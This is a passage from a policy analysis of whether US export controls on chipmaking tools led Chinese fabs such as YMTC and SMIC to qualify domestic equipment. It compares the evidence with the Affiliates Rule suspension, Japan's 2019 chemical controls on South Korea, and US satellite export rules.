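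The results for listed Chinese firms are closer to the lock-in argument. These firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones quickly enough that their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. But the sample covers many industries, and a supplier of cables counts the same as a supplier of etchers. Some ties recorded as ended may also have continued, since the database relies on company filings, websites and news reports, and a listed firm has good reason to stop publicizing its American suppliers.

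### How much business went to Japan and the Netherlands

The House Select Committee obtained sales data from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. As Washington tightened its rules, ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two non-American companies, substantially increased their sales to Chinese firms under US restrictions. The committee concluded that American controls had left foreign toolmakers free to sell billions of dollars of equipment a year to customers that American companies could not supply.

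That conclusion fits Tokyo Electron, which competes with Lam and Applied in etch and deposition, better than it fits ASML. No American company is a major supplier of lithography machines, so when a Chinese fab buys an extra one from ASML, it isn't replacing an American tool. Crosignani and colleagues also cite ASML's sales as an example of Chinese firms getting around American controls. Those sales show that China could still buy advanced foreign equipment, but they are little evidence of whether it switched suppliers.

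The committee also suspects that between 2023 and 2024 Lam moved some sales from restricted firms to newer Chinese companies that were not restricted until later. Such sales make the American loss smaller than one would expect from the lists. They also make any comparison of listed and unlisted firms less reliable, because some unlisted firms may have been buying for listed ones.

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 product categories. Seventeen of these cover equipment, and the American rules of 2022 and 2023 targeted five of those. They compared the change in exports of the targeted products to China after each rule with exports of the same products to other countries and of untargeted products to China. This removes the effects of worldwide swings in demand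 for a product and of anything that affected all trade with China equally.

Equipment exports to China from the other economies in the study rose by 66 per cent relative to these comparisons, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union, 94 per cent for Singapore and 65 per cent for Japan, while Taiwan's exports fell by 38 per cent. The overall rise was 28 per cent after the October 2022 rules and 74 per cent after the late 2023 rules.

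These figures almost certainly overstate how far third-country tools replaced American ones. American toolmakers have factories in Singapore, so some of the machines imported from there were probably American. Much of the European increase must be lithography equipment. Bonnet and colleagues also found no significant change in US exports of the targeted equipment to China, which should have dropped if Chinese fabs had mainly swapped American machines for Japanese ones.

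Extra buying better explains a large part of the rise. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries nearly doubled between December 2022 and December 2023. Fabs had reason to hurry because the Dutch and Japanese governments were introducing their own controls. Chinese industrial policy may also have raised demand for the targeted types of tool in particular, and the main comparison can't separate that from the effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimate fell from 66 to about 37 per cent.

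Some substitution remains after these deductions. The best evidence for it is Japan's 65 per cent, because Japanese companies sell direct alternatives to American tools. That figure is also consistent with Tokyo Electron's faster growth in China between 2018 and 2024. A fab that qualifies a Japanese etcher escapes lock-in to its American supplier but becomes locked in to the Japanese one, and a Chinese toolmaker would later have to overcome that new lock-in.

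### Research, patents and revenue

A toolmaker has to develop a machine before any fab can qualify it, so research and patents could give an early sign of substitution. Liu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using the 2007 rule. BIS had proposed to control 77 categories of products with military uses but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

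The affected firms spent more on research and filed 41 per cent more patent applications. They did not find enough replacements abroad, and their imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 per cent, unlike Chinese imports of chipmaking tools after 2022.

The effect on domestic suppliers of the controlled goods is more relevant to toolmakers. These suppliers' patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361 per cent, but they had filed almost none before. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, or roughly one extra application a year for every fourteen suppliers.

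Liu and colleagues also had to identify these suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. Those records would include suppliers that innovated and won customers because of the controls but might miss those that tried and failed, so the estimate may be too high. The comparison between products is also imperfect because BIS considered whether China could buy an item elsewhere when deciding what to drop, so the controlled products were probably harder to replace to begin with.

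More recent listings reduced revenue more. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) had enough financial data to study 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the Entity List. They estimate that listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its assets by 36 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent, but they found no significant effect on its solvency. They also cite several studies in which listed firms filed more patents or became more research-intensive.

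The two sets of findings are compatible, and the rise in research intensity may partly result from the fall in revenue. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue. A firm that lost 58 per cent of its revenue but kept its research budget unchanged would more than double its research intensity.

Neither result carries over easily to Chinese toolmakers. Albertson and colleagues required three years of data after a listing and their data end in 2024, so they can't have measured the effect on Naura and Piotech, which BIS listed in December 2024. A listing also affects toolmakers differently from most other firms. A listed toolmaker loses access to American parts, but its customers may be losing access to its American competitors at the same time. Piotech's sales, for example, kept growing fast after its listing.

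### Controlled and uncontrolled tools

Comparing types of tool seems to offer a simpler test. Chinese companies have almost none of the world market in lithography, which governments restrict most tightly, and far more in etch and deposition, where many tools remain legal to sell to mature fabs. If controls drove substitution, Chinese companies should have gained most in lithography. Allen cites a Bernstein analysis that found the same pattern across the Chinese chip industry as a whole, with progress depending on the complexity of the technology and the market rather than on how strictly the United States had applied controls.

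Comparing controlled tools with uncontrolled ones can make controls appear to slow substitution even when they speed it up. Governments choose to control tools that China can't easily make, so technical difficulty causes both the strict control and the slow progress. In a made-up example, Chinese companies would gain 15 percentage points of the market in an easy tool and 1 point in a hard one without controls, and controlling a tool adds 5 points. If the government controls only the hard tool, Chinese companies gain 15 points in the easy tool and 6 in the hard one. Their gain is 9 points smaller in the controlled tool, even though the control raised it by 5 points.

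Comparing each tool with its own past doesn't remove the problem, because tools that are harder to make also improve more slowly. Narrower categories would help if they grouped tools of similar difficulty, but difficulty varies widely even within deposition, where Chinese companies do much better in physical vapour deposition than in atomic layer deposition.

The one comparison that favours the toolmakers involves machines for assembly, testing and packaging. These are mostly simpler than wafer-processing tools, and the main American rules largely don't cover them. Chinese companies lost ground in these machines in 2025, though they should have been gaining fastest there if simplicity were all that mattered. The controls may explain the difference, but so may the AI boom, which has increased spending on packaging and testing outside China, where Chinese toolmakers sell little.

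The Semiconductor Industry Association claims that fear also leads fabs to avoid American tools that no rule covers. If so, the uncontrolled tools are no longer a fair comparison, because the controls have affected them too.

### Effects that every fab shares

The same difficulty limits comparisons between fabs. If Chinese tools rise from 10 to 30 per cent of new purchases at listed fabs, and from 10 to 20 per cent at unlisted ones, a study that compares the two groups will attribute 10 points of the increase at listed fabs to the listings. It will leave out the other 10 because they occurred in both groups.

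Allen and the toolmakers disagree about what caused those shared 10 points. If unlisted fabs switched because they feared being listed next, the controls caused the whole 20-point rise at the listed fabs. If they switched because of subsidies, the 50 per cent rule or better Chinese machines, the controls caused only half of it. The studies of listed firms can therefore show what happens when a company loses its supplier, but they can't test whether a general fear of American rules leads the rest of the industry to switch.

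A better test would need a comparison group of fabs in China with the same subsidies, quotas and choice of domestic tools but no reason to fear losing access to American tools. Fabs in China owned by Korean or Taiwanese companies come closest, because Washington has often given them special permission to import American tools. But they probably face less pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese tools, so the comparison still couldn't separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of fearing a cut-off.

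Even a study with a perfect comparison group would have trouble measuring qualification, because supplier ties, customs values and patents are all indirect signs of it. A fab that takes a trial machine from Naura gains a new Chinese supplier in the database, but it may still run every production wafer through its American etchers for another two years.

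## Reports from Chinese fabs on qualifying domestic tools

Reports from inside Chinese fabs can help show whether a fab has only received a Chinese machine, has qualified it, or has chosen it over a foreign machine it could have bought for the same step. The last is the best sign that lock-in to the foreign supplier has weakened, but press reports often don't distinguish among the three. Chinese fabs publish almost nothing about qualification, so reporters rely on unnamed employees and suppliers, or on toolmakers with machines to sell.

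### YMTC's "Plan B"

YMTC is the best-documented case. It opened in 2016 and equipped its first lines mostly with foreign tools. In 2020 Zheng Jiuli, the vice-president in charge of its supply chain, said that more than 80 per cent of its equipment came from the United States and Japan. Zheng added that YMTC had no target for domestic purchases and that setting one would be "unscientific" (*China's top memory chip maker can't wean itself off US for now*, South China Morning Post).

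Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* reported in May 2021 that more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers had spent two years working full time to review where everything in its production lines came from, down to the screws. They scored each supplier for geopolitical risk and counted American parts as the riskiest. After Wuhan's Covid lockdown ended in April 2020, YMTC brought in hundreds of engineers, many from little-known Chinese toolmakers. They worked three shifts a day inside the plant to replace as many foreign tools as possible. One person said senior managers raised their targets for domestic tools almost every month.

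The two accounts conflict on whether YMTC had targets. Zheng spoke on the record but had good reason to reassure the American companies whose machines YMTC still needed. Nikkei's account comes from several people and is far more detailed, so it is probably more accurate.

The review is the best evidence that fear of a cut-off can by itself make a fab start qualifying substitutes, because, as CSIS notes, no significant US control applied to YMTC in 2019. It is weaker evidence that such fear makes a fab switch to them. One person told Nikkei that managers wanted at least to know their alternatives and to have a "Plan B" for a line free from US control. But YMTC kept building lines with American equipment, and the Bernstein analyst Mark Li expected it to keep buying American tools for as long as it could. YMTC had spent money preparing for a cut-off but was delaying the switch, much as Dixit's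 theory of waiting would predict.

Polishing was an exception, and it is the clearest case of Chinese fabs choosing a domestic tool while the American one was available. Hwatsing, a toolmaker in Tianjin, filed a share prospectus in late 2020. According to Nikkei, it showed that SMIC, Hua Hong and YMTC had already widely adopted Hwatsing's polishers, which had once been "a third choice at best". All three chipmakers could still buy polishers from Applied Materials when they made most of those purchases. A prospectus deserves more trust than most vendor claims because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. This early adoption also helps explain why Chinese polishers had gained so much of the world market by 2023. The choice wasn't entirely free of politics, though. A Chinese chip executive told Nikkei that everyone in the industry understood that at least 30 per cent of the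 tools on a new line had to be local.

### After the American engineers left

The October 2022 rules led to the cut-off YMTC had feared. KLA and Lam stopped selling to YMTC and servicing its machines, and BIS added the company to the Entity List two months later.

In April 2023, the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2023) cited industry sources who described a secret YMTC project, called Wudangshan, to make advanced memory with only Chinese equipment. YMTC had placed large orders with Naura and other domestic suppliers. One source said YMTC had asked its suppliers to remove their logos from the machines to lower the risk that Washington would sanction them. If so, outsiders may undercount the Chinese tools in its fabs. Industry experts still saw no workable Chinese substitute for KLA's measuring tools or for foreign lithography machines.

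YMTC also worked to keep its American machines running. According to another *Tech war* article in the South China Morning Post, the company asked Chinese toolmakers to develop replacements for worn parts in its Lam machines, such as the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place during etching. It also looked for companies outside the United States to maintain its equipment. One source warned that yields would gradually decline if this failed.

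The Semiconductor Industry Association had claimed that Chinese fabs replace American tools when they lose American service. YMTC lost that service completely, yet it tried to copy the parts. This makes economic sense because, although a copied chuck also has to pass tests, the chamber around it and most of the recipe stay the same. Lam loses the income from parts, but its machine stays in the process of record.

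TechNode (2024), citing Bloomberg and the research firm TechInsights, reported that by September 2024 Chinese suppliers, including AMEC, Naura and Piotech, were taking over more of YMTC's major production steps, although YMTC still relied on key tools from ASML and Lam. If Chinese machines were carrying out major steps in production, YMTC must have qualified them.

TechInsights also takes chips apart to see how they were made. In *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position*, it described a new YMTC chip with 70 fewer layers than the company's previous 232-layer generation, and it believed YMTC had simplified the design to cope with poor yields from immature Chinese tools. This is plausible because a chip with fewer layers needs shallower holes, which are easier to etch, but TechInsights measured only the layers and inferred the cause. It suspected Chinese tools partly because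 marks on the chip resembled two mountain peaks, which it linked to rumours about Wudangshan. It then treated the lower layer count as further evidence of Chinese tools, which is close to circular.

### Old fabs and new ones

The most useful figures compare YMTC's fabs. Chinese tools make up about 20 per cent of the equipment in the first two, according to Lim's Korean article *World No. 3 YMTC Pursues Up to 70% Localisation of NAND Equipment* (2026). Reuters reported in April 2026 that the share in the third was above 50 per cent, including critical tools for stacking layers. In November it reported a target of at least 60 and possibly 70 per cent for the fourth, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026).

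| YMTC fab | Chinese share of tools | Delivered? | Qualified? | Could YMTC have bought foreign tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | About 20% | Yes | Presumably, since both run near full capacity | American ones until October 2022 |
| Third | Over 50% | Installation under way in April 2026 | Not yet in volume production; start-up due in late 2026 | Few or no American ones; some Japanese and European |
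| Fourth | 60–70% planned | No formal orders by November 2026 | No | Depends on the rules when it orders |

Lock-in has largely persisted at YMTC's first two fabs, where about four-fifths of the machines are still foreign four years after the company's American suppliers left. Lim notes that a company can design a new fab around Chinese tools from the start.

The 20 per cent figure may be too low. In 2021 YMTC was planning for 100,000 wafers a month, and the two fabs now process about 200,000, so it must have added much of that capacity later. For the Chinese share to be that low, YMTC would have had to equip most of the additional lines with stockpiled American machines or tools from third countries. That is possible, but Lim attributes the figure only to industry and brokerage sources.

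The third fab's Chinese share is at least 30 points higher. The company and city are the same, but between the fabs YMTC lost its American suppliers, Chinese tools improved, and Beijing began asking for half the tools on new lines to be domestic. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* describes the plant as the first leading-edge memory fab built to meet that requirement. A fab that ends up just above a quota may have bought Chinese tools mainly to meet it. If the fourth fab reaches 60 or 70 per cent, the quota can't explain the excess, and the loss of American suppliers or better Chinese tools become more likely causes.

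But it would be unwise to rely on the 70 per cent before YMTC has placed any orders, because anonymous sources seem to be less reliable about plans than about machines they can see. In July 2025 supply-chain sources told DIGITIMES that YMTC would start trial runs that year on a line built entirely with domestic tools, according to NewMaxx's post *YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025* (2025). In October market sources said YMTC was aiming for 100 per cent domestic tools across its whole third fab, according to NewMaxx's *China's YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?* (2025). Six months later, as the machines were being installed, the sources who spoke to Reuters put the share at just over half.

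By the second quarter of 2026, YMTC had 14 per cent of the world's NAND shipments and ranked third, although many analysts had expected the loss of its American suppliers to force it out of advanced memory. This success is weak evidence for the quality of Chinese tools, because YMTC's output so far has come from fabs equipped mostly with foreign machines.

The fourth fab will be a harder test because YMTC intends it to make chips with more than 300 layers and still depends on foreign suppliers for lithography and inspection. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) likewise described advanced NAND as still dependent on foreign equipment. However, changing suppliers costs least when a fab is introducing a new process.

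Chinese toolmakers are moving closer to YMTC. DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (August 2026) reported that 17 semiconductor companies had signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan in the same development zone. AMEC expects its Wuhan subsidiary to start work early in 2027, according to TrendForce. Engineers based nearby can examine a fault the same day, which should shorten qualification.

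### SMIC's 800 machines and its idle ones

SMIC has bought at least 800 machines from AMEC, according to Richard Chang, who founded SMIC but no longer runs it. Chang gave the figure on the state broadcaster CCTV in May 2026, as reported in TrendForce's *China's AMEC Reportedly Produces Some of the Most Advanced Etching Tools* (2026).

The 800 machines were delivered over an unstated number of years. Still, a fab doesn't keep buying a machine it can't use, so SMIC has almost certainly qualified AMEC tools for some steps. If each approval covered forty identical machines, 800 machines would mean only about twenty approvals. SMIC probably bought some of them when it could have bought American ones, since it faced no Entity List restrictions until December 2020 and could get licences for its older lines afterwards. That makes SMIC a better example of free choice than YMTC's third fab, but without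 purchase dates, outsiders can't tell how many of the 800 machines SMIC bought when it had an American alternative.

AMEC also says that its etchers are used in the supply chain of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for processes from 65 down to 3 nanometres. TSMC can buy from any toolmaker, so its approval would be the best evidence that AMEC can win customers on merit, without the help of export controls. But TSMC hasn't confirmed how much it uses AMEC's machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*.

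Other vendor claims do not show that fabs have qualified the tools. AMEC has developed 54 types of high-end equipment and wants more than 100 within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). However, a company can develop a type of machine without any fab approving it. Gerald Yin, AMEC's chief executive, has also said that the company decided in December 2023 to enter the market for display-panel equipment and shipped a 150-tonne machine to a production line within 18 months, but his account does not cover qualification, which begins after delivery.

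Tom's Hardware reports that some of SMIC's foreign machines stand idle because their makers, under the sanctions, no longer supply parts and service on normal terms. Figures for tool purchases still include these machines, even though SMIC can't use them. Losing the use of machines in this way could also push a mature fab towards Chinese suppliers, as the Semiconductor Industry Association warned.

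Tom's Hardware also reports that SMIC suffered yield losses in 2025 linked to maintenance and to delays in validating equipment. Trouble maintaining American tools would make Chinese substitutes more attractive, while delays in validating Chinese tools would show that switching is difficult. The article doesn't separate the losses by cause, so they are poor evidence that Chinese tools in particular have hurt SMIC's yield.

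SMIC avoids calling any of its sites "advanced", according to an executive quoted in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. That may help it keep buying foreign tools where export controls depend on what a fab makes. SMIC would have good reason to keep buying them, because the same article reports that foreign machines still far outperform Chinese ones.

### An appeal for production wafers

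Chang and Yin appeared together on CCTV on 17 May to ask Chinese fabs to give domestic tools more time on production lines. Chang said the tools couldn't improve without real trials, and suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk. Yin complained that Chinese customers still chose foreign tools out of habit.

A request for a batch of 100 wafers is very small for a fab that processes 40,000 a month, since it gets through that many in less than two hours. At $3,000 each, the wafers are worth $300,000. Even if the new machine ruined all of them, the loss would be 1.5% of the illustrative $20 million cost of a full qualification.

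A trial of 100 wafers can rule out a bad machine, but it is too small to reveal rare faults, so a fab can't approve a machine on that basis. A fab that agrees to the trial knows it will then be asked to run thousands of wafers.

Fabs struggle to spare thousands of wafers for tool trials when business is good. YMTC's first two fabs ran at 98 per cent of capacity in early 2026, according to Lim, leaving room for about 4,000 extra wafers a month. A follow-up trial of 3,000 wafers would use three-quarters of that spare capacity.

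Yin's explanation, that fabs prefer foreign tools out of habit, suits a toolmaker because it implies that Chinese machines are already good enough. But Yin said in the same broadcast that even the world's largest toolmakers usually need two to three years to tune a new system at a leading fab. A Chinese newcomer is competing with foreign machines that have already had that tuning, so a fab has a practical reason beyond habit not to switch. In 2021, a manager at a Chinese chipmaker described the old attitude more bluntly to Nikkei, asking who would bother to try local machines "that could possibly affect production quality".

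The same manager said that fabs became more willing as the threat of sanctions drew closer, which supports the toolmakers' claim that controls motivate them. The television appeal suggests that many fabs are still not motivated enough. YMTC hardly needs persuading to test Chinese tools, so Chang and Yin were presumably addressing fabs that can still buy foreign ones. If fear of a cut-off were driving those fabs to qualify substitutes as fast as they could, Chang and Yin would have little reason to plead with them on state television more than three years after the October 2022 rules. Tom's Hardware interprets the broadcast as part of Beijing's response to the MATCH Act, meant to speed up qualification before Washington closes the remaining supply lines. If that interpretation is right, Chinese officials also think the fabs are moving too slowly.

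The appeal doesn't show that fabs are shutting Chinese toolmakers out. Toolmakers always want more trial time, and neither Chang nor Yin said how many trials fabs had refused. AMEC's revenue rose by 34 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and the company said some of its high-end products were entering mass production. DIGITIMES, in *AMEC-SMIC*, says the industry is moving from proving that its tools work to proving that they are reliable and productive at scale. Fabs may be buying proven Chinese models freely while limiting trial time for new ones.

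A quota can't easily make fabs use Chinese machines for difficult work, because officials can count how many a fab has bought but can't readily tell how its engineers are using them.

Korean-owned fabs in China also suggest that the risk of being cut off doesn't always push fabs to switch to domestic tools. Samsung and SK Hynix need new licences from Washington every year, and SK Hynix's licence for equipment to expand its Dalian plant is reportedly on hold. Yet Lim reports that the machines they need for existing lines are still arriving normally. These companies are not quite comparable to Chinese-owned fabs, since both also run fabs in Korea and have good reason to use the same tools everywhere.

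Nikkei reports that JHICC, a former memory chipmaker on a US blacklist, has become a key base where Chinese companies test new equipment on a working line. This helps with the shortage of trial time, because every fab would like another to go first and JHICC has less to lose. JHICC can find out whether a machine breaks down or sheds particles, and toolmakers can fix those faults before they approach SMIC. SMIC still has to qualify the machine for its own process.

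TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) suggests that YMTC's third fab could become a proving ground for Chinese tools. YMTC plans to process 50,000 wafers a month there by the end of 2027. At that rate, a Chinese etcher model that handled one step for the whole fab would process as many wafers in a month as 500 of Chang's trials. The toolmakers' argument fits this case well, because YMTC lost its American suppliers and is about to give Chinese ones the production experience that other fabs have been slow to offer.

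Hua Hong may provide the next test. Nikkei reports that it is moving from mature to advanced chips with technical help from Huawei, so it will have to choose tools for new processes. The tools it has qualified so far are not publicly known.

### A quality standard for toolmakers

On 24 November 2026 China released its first quality management standard for chipmaking equipment and components. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026), Naura led the work, which took more than 50 experts three years. AMEC and Piotech took part, as did the chipmaker SMIC and the memory chipmaker CXMT.

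The new standard covers how a toolmaker buys parts and how it designs, builds, delivers and services its machines, but not how well those machines etch wafers. Toolmakers previously relied on general manufacturing standards, which suit mass production better than small batches of customised machines.

The standard could still make qualification cheaper. Before buying a machine, a fab wants to know that the supplier controls its own production and that replacement parts will match the originals. If fabs accepted the standard as proof, each would have fewer checks to repeat. Suppose those checks make up $2 million of the $20 million qualification cost in the earlier example. Without them, ten Chinese etchers would become worthwhile at an 11.5 per cent risk of a cut-off, instead of 12.5 per cent.

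Consistency between machines could matter more. If the fortieth etcher behaves slightly differently from the first, engineers have to readjust the recipe or accept a lower yield. If better quality control cut the yield loss from $15 million to $10 million, the break-even risk would fall from 12.5 to 10 per cent, even if checks cost the same.

These gains depend on whether fabs trust the standard enough to drop some of their own audits. SMIC and CXMT's involvement should help, since they know what a fab looks for. But Naura benefits from a standard that its own machines can meet, and fabs will probably keep their audits until certified tools prove more reliable than uncertified ones.

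## Whether customers return when restrictions are lifted

YMTC has not been able to return to the American suppliers it lost in 2022, so its growing use of Chinese tools doesn't show which suppliers it would choose if it could buy from both. Washington has let customers resume buying American chip tools only once, when it suspended the Affiliates Rule, and those customers had been cut off only briefly. Older disputes over chemicals and satellites lasted long enough for buyers to adopt substitutes, but those products differ from chip tools in ways that affect the comparison.

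### Six weeks of the Affiliates Rule

Within days of the rule appearing in late September 2025, Applied Materials forecast that it would reduce the company's fiscal 2026 revenue by $600 million (Reuters, *Applied Materials flags $600 million revenue hit in 2026*, 2025). The rule made it harder to supply certain parts and services as well as machines. When BIS suspended the rule in November, executives said this would restore about $600 million of sales (S and Chakravarty, *Applied Materials Take Big Hit from Curbs to China Exports*, 2025).

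That statement was a forecast of what Applied could legally sell again. The company's 2026 results only partly show whether customers placed the orders. The first-quarter figures below come from Applied Materials (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from a later release by Applied Materials (2026). The second-quarter figures are rounded.

| Fiscal quarter | Revenue from China, fiscal 2025 ($ million) | Revenue from China, fiscal 2026 ($ million) |
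|---|---|---|
| First (to late January) | 2,243 | 2,095 |
| Second (to late April) | about 1,800 | about 2,100 |
| Third (to late July) | 2,548 | 2,506 |

Revenue over the three quarters was slightly higher than a year earlier, so Chinese customers did not leave in large numbers. But the totals can't show whether the $600 million came back, because it amounts to only $150 million a quarter if spread evenly over the year. Applied's Chinese revenue had risen by about $750 million between the second and third quarters of fiscal 2025, before the rule existed.

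Applied's results for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 do not clearly show the rule's effect. Chinese revenue fell by $148 million, almost exactly a quarter of the forecast loss, and the rule was in force for the first two weeks of the quarter. But revenue from South Korea fell by $209 million in the same quarter, and the rule was not aimed at Korean customers. Delayed shipments make the effect harder to isolate. Particle.news' *Applied Materials Beats Q4, Lifts Outlook as China Curbs Darken 2026* puts Applied's unshipped products from the previous quarter at about $110 million. If all of these shipped after the suspension, the underlying fall in Chinese revenue was about 12 per cent instead of 7.

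Applied's forecasts changed more than its revenue did. In November 2025, Dickerson expected Chinese spending on wafer-processing equipment to fall in 2026, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). By August 2026, Hill expected Applied's own Chinese revenue to rise that calendar year. In Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he credited investment in 28-nanometre logic chips, where he said the company had "strong technology differentiation and share".

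Many fabs at 28 nanometres can legally buy either American or Chinese tools, so Applied's sales growth there is the best sign in its accounts that customers with a choice still choose American machines. But Applied's "calendar 2026" includes an extra week, which adds about 2 per cent to revenue, and some of the growth may come from affiliates of listed companies stockpiling before the suspension ends on 10 January 2027.

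Analysts were already debating Applied's position in China when BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. S and Chakravarty quote analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, who wondered whether Applied was doing worse there than its peers because it was losing share. Applied firmly denied losing share. Whether or not it was, six weeks of the rule can't explain why it was doing worse than its peers.

### Why so short a break proves little

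BIS suspended the rule six weeks after it appeared, whereas qualifying a tool on an advanced line reportedly takes 18 to 24 months. A fab that ordered a Chinese etcher on the day the rule appeared might not have received it before the suspension. The fab's recipes for American tools were still current, its engineers still knew the machines, and its stock of spare parts could probably cover the gap. Customers who resumed buying from American suppliers in November 2025 had therefore not yet switched away from them.

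The rule may still have lasting effects that are not yet visible. If an affiliate took it as a warning and began qualifying Chinese tools in October 2025, it would finish between April and October 2027 and keep buying American machines until then. Sales to that fab in 2026 would look the same as sales to a fab that had ignored the rule.

The suspension gave such a fab little reason to stop qualifying substitutes. BIS granted it for a year and then for two more months, and qualifying a substitute takes longer than that.

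The suspension also reopened only a small part of the market. The $600 million is about 7 per cent of Applied's Chinese revenue in fiscal 2025, while restrictions of all kinds had shut the company out of more than a fifth of Chinese demand. TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Dickerson said Applied could no longer supply China's memory makers or its mature-node market. Given the sales at 28 nanometres, he can only have meant some of those customers. But the suspension did not help the fabs that lost their American suppliers years ago, which are the most likely to have qualified substitutes.

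Customers can also return only if suppliers are willing to sell to them. In the quarter when BIS suspended the rule, Applied recorded a $253 million charge to settle an export-control case with the agency. The settlement may lead Applied to check Chinese orders more slowly, or to refuse doubtful ones that would have been legal. Crosignani and colleagues suspected similar caution when American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that were on no list. Applied would also risk only a small share of its revenue by being careful. The disputed $600 million was less than 2 per cent of its fiscal 2026 revenue, which was $34.45 billion according to EconoTimes' *Applied Materials Revenue Rises 53% to Record $10.41 Billion* (2026).

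A proper test would compare the tools each affected subsidiary ordered for each process step before September 2025 with those it ordered after November, and record which Chinese tools it had in trials. Applied and its competitors have the order data but do not publish it.

### Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korea

The dispute between Japan and South Korea lasted much longer. In July 2019, amid a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences to ship three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a tough, clear plastic used in flexible displays.

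Kim describes Japan's controls as a threat that restricted nothing in practice. That is about right for the period as a whole, but less so for the first months. Japanese customs recorded no hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea in August 2019, before officials began granting licences. Japan returned to simpler licensing for all three materials in March 2023, when relations improved, and restored South Korea to its list of trusted destinations that summer.

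Figures from the Korea International Trade Association show how far buyers had moved by then.

| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Early 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42% | 13% | 8% |
| Photoresist | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | – | 33% |

The last full year in the table, 2022, is the year before the formal easing. But Korean chipmakers could have returned to Japanese hydrogen fluoride before then, with some paperwork and risk, because Japan had been licensing shipments since late 2019. Instead they kept moving away from it, and their imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $8 million in 2022.

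Japan restricted all three materials under the same rule in the same month, so Korean buyers had equal reason to distrust the supply of each. Yet Japan lost about four-fifths of its share in hydrogen fluoride and only about a sixth in photoresist. Distrust alone can't explain that difference, which probably comes from how hard each material was to replace.

Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound, and fabs need it to be extremely pure. A laboratory can measure most impurities before the acid touches a wafer. If a new supplier's acid is as pure as the old one's, the fab can keep much of its recipe and start using the acid in less sensitive steps. South Korea also had companies close to the required standard. Soulbrain, which already supplied chipmakers, expanded its production of high-purity acid within months, and SK Materials began making the gas form in 2020.

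Photoresist makers keep their formulas secret and tune each one to a particular layer and lithography process. Switching to a different photoresist can change the width of the lines on the chip, so engineers have to adjust the exposure and look for new kinds of defect. Qualifying a new photoresist is therefore much closer to qualifying an etcher. Japanese companies also make most of the world's photoresist, including nearly all of the supply for EUV lithography.

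Fewer buyers left Japanese suppliers than even the modest fall in Japan's photoresist share suggests. Some of the replacement photoresist for EUV lithography came from Belgium, where a venture controlled by the Japanese company JSR makes it. The Korean fab that bought it avoided the Japanese licence requirement but stayed with a Japanese supplier, much as Chinese fabs have bought American tools shipped from Singapore and Malaysia.

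The polyimide figures are the least reliable of the three because the customs category also covers other grades. Phone makers also found an alternative to polyimide film, which Samsung used in its first folding phone but replaced with ultra-thin glass in its 2020 models. It is hard to imagine a similar substitute for most chip tools, but a fab can sometimes redesign a process to avoid its hardest step. TechInsights believed YMTC had done this by making a chip with fewer layers.

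Government help also mattered in South Korea, where the state paid for research and plants, and many consumers were boycotting Japanese goods. But the government set no quota for what Samsung or SK Hynix had to buy, and neither company would risk its yield to make a political point. Their continued use of Korean acid is therefore good evidence that the acid worked well enough.

The acid case is weaker evidence of a new lock-in. A fab can switch acid suppliers and switch back with little trouble, so the Japanese companies would have regained their orders if their product had been clearly better or cheaper. They lost the orders because competitors had closed the gap. The best parallel among chip tools is Hwatsing's polishers, which Chinese fabs chose while they could still buy American ones.

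### Satellites without American parts

American satellite makers faced restrictions for much longer than Korean chipmakers did. After two US companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts to the State Department's list of controlled military goods, effective March 1999. European companies then needed the department's permission to use American components, and in practice they could not launch satellites containing those components on China's cheap rockets.

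The industry blamed the rules for a collapse in its market share. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, put the US share of commercial satellite sales at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, reported a smaller decline, from an average of 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent afterwards.

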